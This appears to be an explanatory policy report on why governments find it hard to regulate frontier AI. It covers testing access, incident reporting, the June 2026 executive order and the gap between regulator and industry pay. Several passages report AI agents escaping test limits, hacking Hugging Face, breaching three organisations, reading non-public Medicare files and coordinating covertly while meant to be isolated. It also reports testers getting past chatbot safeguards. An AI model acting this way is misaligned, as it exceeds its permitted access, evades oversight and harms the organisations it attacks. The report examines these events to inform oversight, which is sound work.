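# Why governments find it hard to regulate frontier AI without simply slowing it down

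## What it means to regulate frontier AI without slowing it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the few companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of work, from writing software to answering chemistry questions, whereas older systems did one job, such as recognising faces. The frontier moves with every new release, so a statute needs a firmer definition. California's SB 53 sets three conditions, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025): the developer designed the model for general output, the model adapts to a wide range of tasks, and its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning.

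Governments want some control over frontier AI models because a few of the dangers are no longer hypothetical. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

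A government that wants fewer such events can write a targeted rule, which restricts only the models or practices that carry a specified danger. For example, a law could allow every release except those that fail a test for hacking ability. The government can also use a blunt measure, such as a ban, a suspension or a general pause, which holds back safe and dangerous activity alike. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a suspension in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to its newest models.

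Here, one rule is more effective than another if it prevents more severe harm for the same delay to harmless work. Severe harm means something on the scale of a major cyberattack, a biological weapon or a system that its developer can no longer control. Delay matters because the harmless work is worth a lot. A House of Commons committee calculated that AI could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A rule has to be judged on both harm and delay, because a permanent ban, if it held, would prevent all such harm, and having no rule would cause no delay. Regulating "without slowing" means holding up dangerous models while delaying harmless work as little as possible.

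### What a targeted rule needs

A targeted rule requires five things: knowledge of the models, staff who can interpret that knowledge, legal text that is ready in time, a definition of who the rule covers, and a test or duty that matches the danger. A blunt measure such as a halt requires much less, because an official can order it without knowing which model is dangerous.

Developers know far more about their models than any government does. Much of this information gap comes from ordinary commercial secrecy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers keep what they know about their products largely proprietary, and commercial considerations often make it hard for them to share their risk assessments. The gap is worse for models that a company uses only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators have no independent way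 to find out which of these systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. Disclosure alone would not close the gap completely, because developers themselves cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge when they train a new model.

Test results help a government office only if its staff can interpret them. The European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in September 2026. The 60-member scientific panel that advises it on frontier models was appointed only in June. The unit's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's frontier AI testing centre CAISI (renamed CAISSI in the autumn), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British equivalent's budget, AP's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a finding of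 "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise". It adds that firms will readily offer regulators the expertise they lack, but that this expertise is hard to separate from the firms' own interests.

Governments can regulate frontier AI too early or too late. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench a rule that does not work, and one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed. Legislatures are mostly too slow. "Governments consider things in time scales of years, not weeks or months," the British MP Darren Jones told the New York Times. Even if the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, passed tomorrow, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, as *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford,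 2026) points out.

A rule also has to specify which developers it covers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments set a threshold on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it is easier to measure than danger and serves as a proxy for capability and risk. But California's legislators conceded in the text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk. California also does not require developers to register, so officials must work out for themselves which ones exceed the threshold. Rules can also leave out stages of development. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before release, although OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during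 a test.

That leaves the question of what a developer must show or do. A rule can set a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful or help a person do it. Or it can impose a duty, as SB 53 does by having developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while the state checks their claims. Either way, somebody has to decide how much danger is too much. The Commons committee listed missing definitions of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. It had heard that companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised voluntary tests of hacking ability in August 2026, but that the official gave no immediate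 details of the metrics. A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found the framework still unpublished, which left outsiders unable to judge whether the tests track the danger.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the quality of the knowledge. Every number in it is invented. Suppose that developers release 20 models in a year, that 2 of them are dangerous and 18 are safe, and that a 60-day hold gives a developer enough time to fix a dangerous model. (Without that last assumption a hold only postpones the harm.)

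Holding all 20 models for 60 days each delays them by a total of 20 × 60 = 1,200 model-days, and no dangerous model gets through. If the government has a good test, which catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, it holds on average 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 of the 2 dangerous models and 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 of the 18 safe ones. The total delay falls to 3.4 × 60 = 204 model-days, but the test misses an average of 0.4 dangerous models. With a poor test, which catches 50% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones, the government holds on average 1 dangerous model and 5.4 safe ones.

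| Policy | Models held | Total delay (model-days) | Delay to safe models (model-days) | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | 20 | 1,200 | 1,080 | 0 |
| Good test | 3.4 | 204 | 108 | 0.4 |
| Poor test | 6.4 | 384 | 324 | 1 |

The poor test delays safe models three times as long as the better test and lets through more than twice as many dangerous ones. So a government with poor knowledge gets a rule that is both slower and less safe, rather than one that trades some delay for safety or some risk for speed.

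The case for holding every model is also stronger when regulators know less about which models are dangerous. Replacing the good test with a hold on every model would stop another 0.4 dangerous models on average and delay safe models by another 972 model-days, or 2,430 model-days for each extra dangerous model stopped. Replacing the poor test with the same hold would bring that last figure down to 756 model-days. Someone who thinks one dangerous release is as bad as 1,000 model-days of delay to safe models should therefore prefer the good test to the blanket hold, and the blanket hold to the poor test.

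The example understates the delay from targeted rules because it assumes the test takes no time. If all 20 models had to wait for their results, each day of testing would add 20 model-days of delay. If testing took about 50 days, the good test would cause as much total delay as holding every model.

### Who governs frontier AI in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | What applies to developers |
|---|---|
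| European Union | The AI Act, a binding law with fines of up to 3% of yearly turnover |
| US states | Binding laws built on disclosure in California, New York and Illinois |
| US federal law | No frontier AI statute; three serious bills on the table |
| US federal executive | Voluntary testing and a voluntary accord with six companies |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute; voluntary testing by a government institute |

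The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission has made little use of these powers so far. By early December it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-ins, and Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January.

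In the United States, state laws set the baseline for compliance. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that this will last, because leading Democratic proposals would make federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of models before release. In September, he and six companies signed a one-page accord on internal controls and audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim for a board review by the end of January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

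Companies that volunteer are under some pressure to do so. One of the bills, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a release, and Hashim and colleagues remark that this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Commerce's action against Anthropic in June fits that reading, because a company that knows officials can suspend its product has a strong reason to volunteer.

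Testing in Britain is voluntary. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests and researches frontier models but has no regulatory powers, so it could not require Anthropic to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release. Anthropic chose not to, which was a first for a major model according to a September 2026 overview on Mondaq. On 1 December, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluation. Britain therefore has well-regarded testers who depend on companies to invite them, whereas the EU has legal powers but a small staff to use them.

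### Two rival claims

One view is that governments could write good targeted rules but lack the will. The progress of a bill on safety testing is consistent with this. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted it quickly in April 2026, after Anthropic warned about the hacking ability of its Mythos model, but five months later no vote was expected soon. Trahan told the New York Times that few colleagues shared their urgency; some wanted to wait for the midterm elections, and others did not want to restrain an industry that Trump wanted to keep free of regulation.

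Voters seem more willing than their representatives to regulate AI. Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that means slower development, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. But the Senate would need 67 votes to override a Trump veto, and the Democrats will have 56 seats there in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

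It is hard to separate a government's will to regulate from its ability, because CAISI's $10 million in funding is itself a political choice. Governments that have already shown the will to legislate provide better evidence. If will were all that governments lacked, the EU should soon have targeted rules that work.

The other claim is that slowing frontier AI is the right goal, so rules should not be designed to avoid it. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to slow frontier development because capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards, and that other major developers backed him. A campaign group called Irreplaceable wants all frontier development halted. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst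 harms*, 2026) that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation, which makes the pause a step toward targeted rules.

In the worked example, the danger lies in particular models, which a good enough test can identify. But if the danger comes from the speed of the whole field, and above all from AI systems that build their successors with little human involvement, testing one model at a time will not find it. Even then, the remedy might be narrower than a general pause. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require meaningful human oversight of frontier development, and Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A ban on that one practice would still be a targeted rule. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* sets out the usual objection to a general pause, which is that even if it is feasible in principle, it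 would be unlikely to last because the United States and China each fear falling behind the other.

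## What governments know about models before and after release

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) opened non-public files in an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. A government that wants to learn of such events sooner has to shorten both the time developers take to notice them and the time they take to report them.

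### What only the developer sees

Four kinds of information about a model stay inside the company that develops it unless the company decides to share them. Training runs show how fast the model's abilities are growing. Internal use shows how the model behaves when the company's engineers give it real work, sometimes before outsiders know it exists. Test logs record every step the model took. The fourth kind is near misses, in which the model broke through a limit without doing any known damage.

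Logs matter because a final score may not show how the model reached it. In Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight but makes a huge mistake in the process. A tester who checked only the booking would pass it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July is a more serious case. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, studied the agents' records. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which a pass or fail mark would not have shown.

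Developers have a competitive reason to keep records of which abilities appeared in a training run, and when, to themselves, because a rival could use them to guess which methods work and how soon a product will ship. According to a proposal for funding CAISI from IFP, a Washington think tank, what does get out circulates among experts, and policymakers get occasional briefings that are "high-level and sanitized". Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China's government is stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from American companies. If so, he points out, it has more extensive access to frontier models than the US government has.

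### Voluntary testing agreements

The simplest way for a government to see a model before release is to ask the developer for it, as CAISI and UK AISI both do. In earlier agreements with CAISI, OpenAI and Anthropic promised access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for telling the public about the tests. CAISI has since signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reported.

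Voluntary access has worked in part, and the best evidence comes from the UK. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared two system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. It found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list multiple vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. Developers choose what goes into a card, so the missing credit does not prove that CAISI found nothing. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, and that this access had helped to identify risks in advance.

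Early access also let the British government warn businesses. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, on 7 April. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that it outperformed previous frontier models, with the largest improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. The following week, the UK government used these results in an open letter to business leaders, warning that Mythos was substantially better at cyber offence than any other model the institute had assessed, and that frontier capabilities were now doubling every four months instead of every eight. In the United States, CISA, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP.

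When companies give governments access to their models voluntarily, they can also withhold it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic launched the model on 1 September for approved partners only and did not give UK AISI access, though it had given access to similar organisations in the United States. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* added that Anthropic had given no reason, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had just received the older Mythos 5. Testing an older model can still be informative, but it can't show whether the new one is more dangerous.

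Later that month the obstacle was political. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that UK AISI would not get new models from either company. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the British before release, but it had reversed that request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). UK AISI's access had therefore depended on the US government's consent as well as the companies'. By the start of December it was publishing results on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so it had regained access to at least one developer's models.

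Even good test results may not reach many parts of a government. When the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister on 4 September about the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits, it cited what "has been widely reported" (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to UK AISI's director that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. In the United States, the administration has stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and Transformer found that CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to suspend Anthropic's models in June.

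### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June aimed to make early access more regular, at least for hacking ability. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) has three main steps. First, security agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Second, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners". Third, the developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first. Under the order, none of this may be read as a mandatory licence.

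Some developers were cooperating before the framework was ready. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6's debut on 9 July, and that Google said on 21 July that it had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that a company that refuses also risks its reputation. Pressure from officials works only while they keep it up and the company cares about Washington's goodwill.

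The Congressional Research Service identified three ways the order could leave gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to reveal the risks. The text of the order also leaves a gap because its benchmark measures cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered model.

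Outsiders cannot tell how large these gaps are while the framework stays unpublished. Fortune (2026) reported that the public did not even know who the trusted partners were, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. There is a good reason to keep test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them, but that reason does not obviously apply to the criteria for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, which leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch a mistake. It proposes adding federally funded research centres as assessors, which already hold defence contracts, have secure facilities and do not depend on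 developers for money.

### Time and computing power

The 30 days are a maximum, and an earlier draft of the order had allowed 90, according to Tom's Hardware. Few public documents give the number of days testers had with a particular model before release, but dates are available for one exercise after release. UK AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models between 25 and 28 July and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

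Those figures show why testers need a lot of runs. Unsanctioned actions turned up in about 8% of them. If every run carried the same independent 8% chance, a tester with time for only 10 runs would have had a chance of more than 40% of seeing nothing wrong. With 50 runs that chance falls below 2%. (The real rate will differ between models, and some kinds of misbehaviour are probably much rarer, which would push the number of runs up further.)

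Each run can be long, and somebody has to read the results. IFP points out that evaluators must experiment with the software around a model to bring out its full ability, then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, brute-forced it or failed because the question was faulty. Preparing the test takes even longer. UK AISI needed five months to design, build and secure its hardest simulated attack, which GPT-6.2 Astra solved in just over five hours the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Five months is about five times the American review window, so a tester who starts building such a test when the model arrives can't finish it in time.

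All those runs use computing power, and only the developer of a closed model can supply the model to run. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls this a "tokenocracy", in which only people who can afford to run the models can hold their makers to account (tokens are the units of text in which developers price use). Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports his account of the Hugging Face investigation, which METR and a second safety group, Redwood Research, carried out with $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. A government centre may find the bill more manageable, since IFP's budget for a well-equipped CAISI puts computing at only 8% of the cost of staff and overheads.

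After release, a government can test a model as any customer would, without the developer's permission. The US Government Accountability Office did this covertly with four popular chatbots in spring 2026, and got past the safeguards on each in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. But the findings became public only on 18 November, and a government can't use this method to test models that aren't yet on sale.

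### Models that have not left the company

A rule that takes effect at release gives a government no information about a model that the developer is still keeping to itself. The American review window, for example, counts back from the date a developer plans to give the model to partners, so a developer with no such plan has no review window. The order lets a developer ask whether a model still under development is covered, but the developer has to raise the question.

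Frontier models can already do harm, sometimes before they are released. Broadband Breakfast reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Testing the unreleased model just before its release would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

It is also hard to say when a model has been released. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a forum post about the company's compliance with its own safety policy, quotes Anthropic's risk update to show that the company deployed Mythos internally before giving it to a small group outside. The post argues that the launch partners had the model well before the announcement on 7 April. If so, a rule tied to the public launch would have missed both the internal use and the first external use.

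California's SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models to a limited extent. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from that use. The state learns what the developer concluded but doesn't see the logs. A model can also go from first internal use to launch within a single quarter.

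### Incident reports

A reporting duty should help most after something has gone wrong. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

The California and New York reporting deadlines both start only when the developer notices an incident. If California's had applied to the Medicare case, and OpenAI had discovered the event on 1 August, the earliest date consistent with its account, the report would have been due on 16 August, 25 days before OpenAI actually told the Australian government. New York's deadline would have brought the report forward by at most 37 days. At least 44 of the 84 days would have passed before either deadline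 began, because OpenAI did not yet know there was anything to report.

The Medicare case also probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law's list covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control, but only where someone is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The last item is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that reads files it should not have seen does not clearly fit any of these. A lower threshold would bring in more near misses, but it would also give a small office more reports to read. Reporting the case to California would not by itself have informed the Australian government.

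Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published the detailed public accounts on 26 August, and no regulator published one. Frazier said that METR and Redwood worked unpaid and without all the relevant files. "We don't know how deep that hack went into OpenAI systems," he told the Broadband Breakfast panel. Unlike air crash investigators, who can demand the wreckage, the two groups had to work with what OpenAI gave them. The Associated Press notes that the large developers can limit outside evaluators' access or choose not to use them.

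The three break-ins by Anthropic's models took even longer to become public. They happened during evaluations dating back to April, and the company disclosed them on 30 July, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

### Binding requests and whistleblowers

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can send a developer a formal request for specific information, with a deadline, and can fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. CAISI and UK AISI have no comparable power and must rely on developers' goodwill. The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins may well produce the files that METR and Redwood lacked.

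But officials have to know what to ask about. The Commission made its requests after the companies' disclosures, and it could not have enforced them before August 2026. If it had written to OpenAI in July about Australia's Medicare portal, the company could have truthfully replied that it knew of no incident. A request for all logs of unsanctioned behaviour would avoid this problem, but a unit of about 40 people would then have to read them.

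Whistleblowers can fill some of this gap, because an employee may know about a near miss that fits no legal category and that no official has thought to ask about. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming would have to rely on general employment law.

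A single insider can get a government's attention. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes after a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI development, though other alarming news arrived in the same weeks and may have mattered more. Such a public warning is less useful to a regulator than a document, and a government cannot count on someone resigning. Wiblin sees signs that the new Congress might have supermajorities for whistleblower protections and for mandatory incident reports to Congress, but he thinks the evidence of support is weaker than for measures such as tighter export controls on China.

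## The gap between government and industry pay

The people who could interpret test logs for a government can earn several times as much at the companies whose models they would test. Governments will probably never match what developers pay. But UK AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff at salaries well below market rates, so pay can't be the only reason other governments struggle to recruit.

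### What each side pays

The top salary on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most professional staff in the US government, was $195,200 in Washington in 2025. Agencies can add yearly bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. But salary and bonuses together could not exceed $250,600. Someone at the top of the scale could therefore get at most $55,400 in bonuses, or about 28% of salary, even if OPM had approved 50%. OPM can raise pay for a few posts above the limit through critical position pay.

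Most UK AISI offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest* notice for technical researchers. Each offer combines a civil service base salary with a "technical allowance". At the highest level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer also pays 28.97% into a pension, but only on the base. At the highest level, that comes to about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if it applied to the full £145,000.

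The European Commission pays the roughly 40 people in its AI safety unit according to the EU's own staff grades. They pay tax to the EU instead of national income tax, so their gross salaries aren't directly comparable to British or American ones.

Developers pay a large share of compensation in stock, which makes their figures harder to interpret. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a workforce of roughly 4,000, according to *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. The closest comparison with UK AISI is OpenAI's British subsidiary. Its accounts show an average of 110 staff in 2025, at a total cost of £258 million (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

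Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*, a Swedish report on the same accounts, divides the £2.3 million per person into about £791,000 of salary and £1.5 million of shares. The share figure is a cost that OpenAI entered in its books, and the staff have not received it in cash. Leaving the shares out altogether, the average salary was still about five and a half times UK AISI's top technical offer. (OpenAI gave some research and engineering staff one-off bonuses in August 2025, some of them worth millions of dollars, which may have pushed the average up.)

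Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows that the company spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 staff in its latest quarter, or about $322,000 each, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. About $1.1 billion of that was stock. The rest, which covers salary, benefits and payroll taxes, comes to roughly $115,000 per person for the quarter, or $460,000 a year.

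These averages are a poor guide to what a typical employee earns, because a few very large awards can raise them a lot. Anthropic's figure also leaves out the cost of its restricted stock units, which are promises of shares, because the company starts to count that cost only in the quarter when it lists. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that, at the end of June, the company had not yet counted $26.8 billion of stock awards of all kinds in its accounts. That is about $5 million for each current employee, though some of the awards went to people who are not on the staff.

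Pay for particular jobs better shows the choice a recruit faces. OpenAI must state base salaries when it applies for US work visas, and Inc. Russia reports that those for researchers ranged from $245,000 to $685,000 before stock and bonuses. Even the lowest was about $50,000 above the General Schedule's ceiling. According to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a new PhD at an AI company often gets total pay of twice that ceiling, and a senior researcher five times or more.

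Safety work in industry also pays well. OpenAI advertised $555,000 plus stock for a Head of Preparedness to manage severe risks from its models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. In June 2026, UK AISI advertised for a director at £100,000 to £162,500. The top of that range is about $211,000 at $1.30 to the pound, the rate also used for the comparisons below.

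The gap extends to jobs that need no technical skill. The Standard's *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that in 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrator to manage calendars and expense claims at $140,000 to $190,000 plus stock. The top of that range was about $5,000 below the most that a US government scientist on the General Schedule could earn in Washington in 2025.

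### Budgets and headcounts

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts the budget at about $15 million, because CAISI also received a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. For 2027 the White House requested $27 million, of which $11 million is the base and $16 million is for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress.

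Congress is considering smaller and larger amounts. A bill by Representative Obernolte, H.R. 9363, would make CAISI permanent and allow it $20 million a year, less than the White House asked for, though Congress would still have to provide the money separately. Obernolte told a hearing in July that the real need was "closer to $100 million a year". He had proposed an amendment for that amount in June but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

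IFP estimated how much funding CAISI would need for the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gives it. It found that $26 million a year would pay for a centre that could run its core tests on new American and foreign models but do little else, while a centre that could do everything in the plan would need $84 million.

UK AISI has about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical, according to the advert for its director. The Associated Press puts CAISI's annual budget at one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies that UK AISI gets about $80 million a year. Counting the loan would raise CAISI's budget to nearly a fifth of UK AISI's. IFP instead compares each centre's budget with its government's whole budget, and calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year, or 85 times CAISI's appropriation, to match Britain.

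Both comparisons can be right because the US government is much larger than the British one, but the figures don't match exactly. Getting from $80 million to $850 million requires a US budget more than ten times Britain's, while total federal spending is only about four times total British public spending. IFP may have counted British spending more narrowly. The unadjusted budgets are the better guide to what the two centres can do, since testing a model costs about the same for either government. IFP's ratio is a better measure of how much priority each government gives the work.

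### What $10 million buys

IFP's cost model multiplies a salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover benefits and overhead, which gives a total cost of about $350,000 per person. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves nothing for computing.

The model then adds 10% for other overheads, and sets outside contracts at 10% and computing at 8% of the total so far. Each dollar spent on staff therefore requires total spending of $1.298 (1.10 × 1.18), so a budget supports one person for every $454,000 or so ($350,000 × 1.298).

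| Annual budget | Source of the figure | Staff, with no other costs | Staff, with overheads, contracts and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation | 28 | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus loan | 42 | 33 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 57 | 44 |
| $27 million | White House request for 2027 | 77 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate of full need | 240 | 184 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's estimate | 285 | 220 |

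Some of these people would be managers and support staff. IFP assumes between six and ten technical staff for each support worker, so about 19 or 20 of the 22 would do technical work. Only a little over half of UK AISI's staff are technical, and many of the others work in policy, operations and national security. With that mix, CAISI's appropriation would pay for about a dozen testers. IFP acknowledges that using one salary for everyone in the model overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

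Those testers would have to deal with several developers at once. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, says companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers who work directly on safety, security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, while CAISI's appropriation stayed the same. At its latest rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of CAISI's annual appropriation on staff about every 13 hours.

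A small staff also lengthens the delay that a targeted rule causes. If two developers submit models in the same week and the government has only one team that can test them, the team has to delay one model or test both less thoroughly.

### Hiring rules, clearances and stock

A well-qualified person who accepts a government salary may still wait months to start. LawAI found that even the US government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. Frontier AI specialists expect to go from application to first day in about one week, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), an account by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates British civil service hiring.

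Security clearance can take even longer. LawAI estimates that a US Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with special access takes six months to over a year. If vetting began only after a six-month hiring process, a recruit could wait 18 months or more for full access. The June 2026 executive order makes this delay a bigger problem for tests of models' hacking ability, because its benchmark is classified.

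Only US citizens can get these clearances, and a large share of AI experts working in the United States are not citizens. LawAI adds that the rules on past drug use may exclude or discourage others, especially from Silicon Valley. By contrast, UK AISI's notice for researchers says the institute may be able to hire people of any nationality. The institute requires a basic security check and strongly prefers candidates who could pass a counter-terrorism check.

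An official who owned shares in Anthropic and tested its models would gain or lose money depending on the results, so US rules restrict such holdings. The America First Policy Institute says recruits from industry would have to sell most of their stock in private technology companies, as well as give up their industry income.

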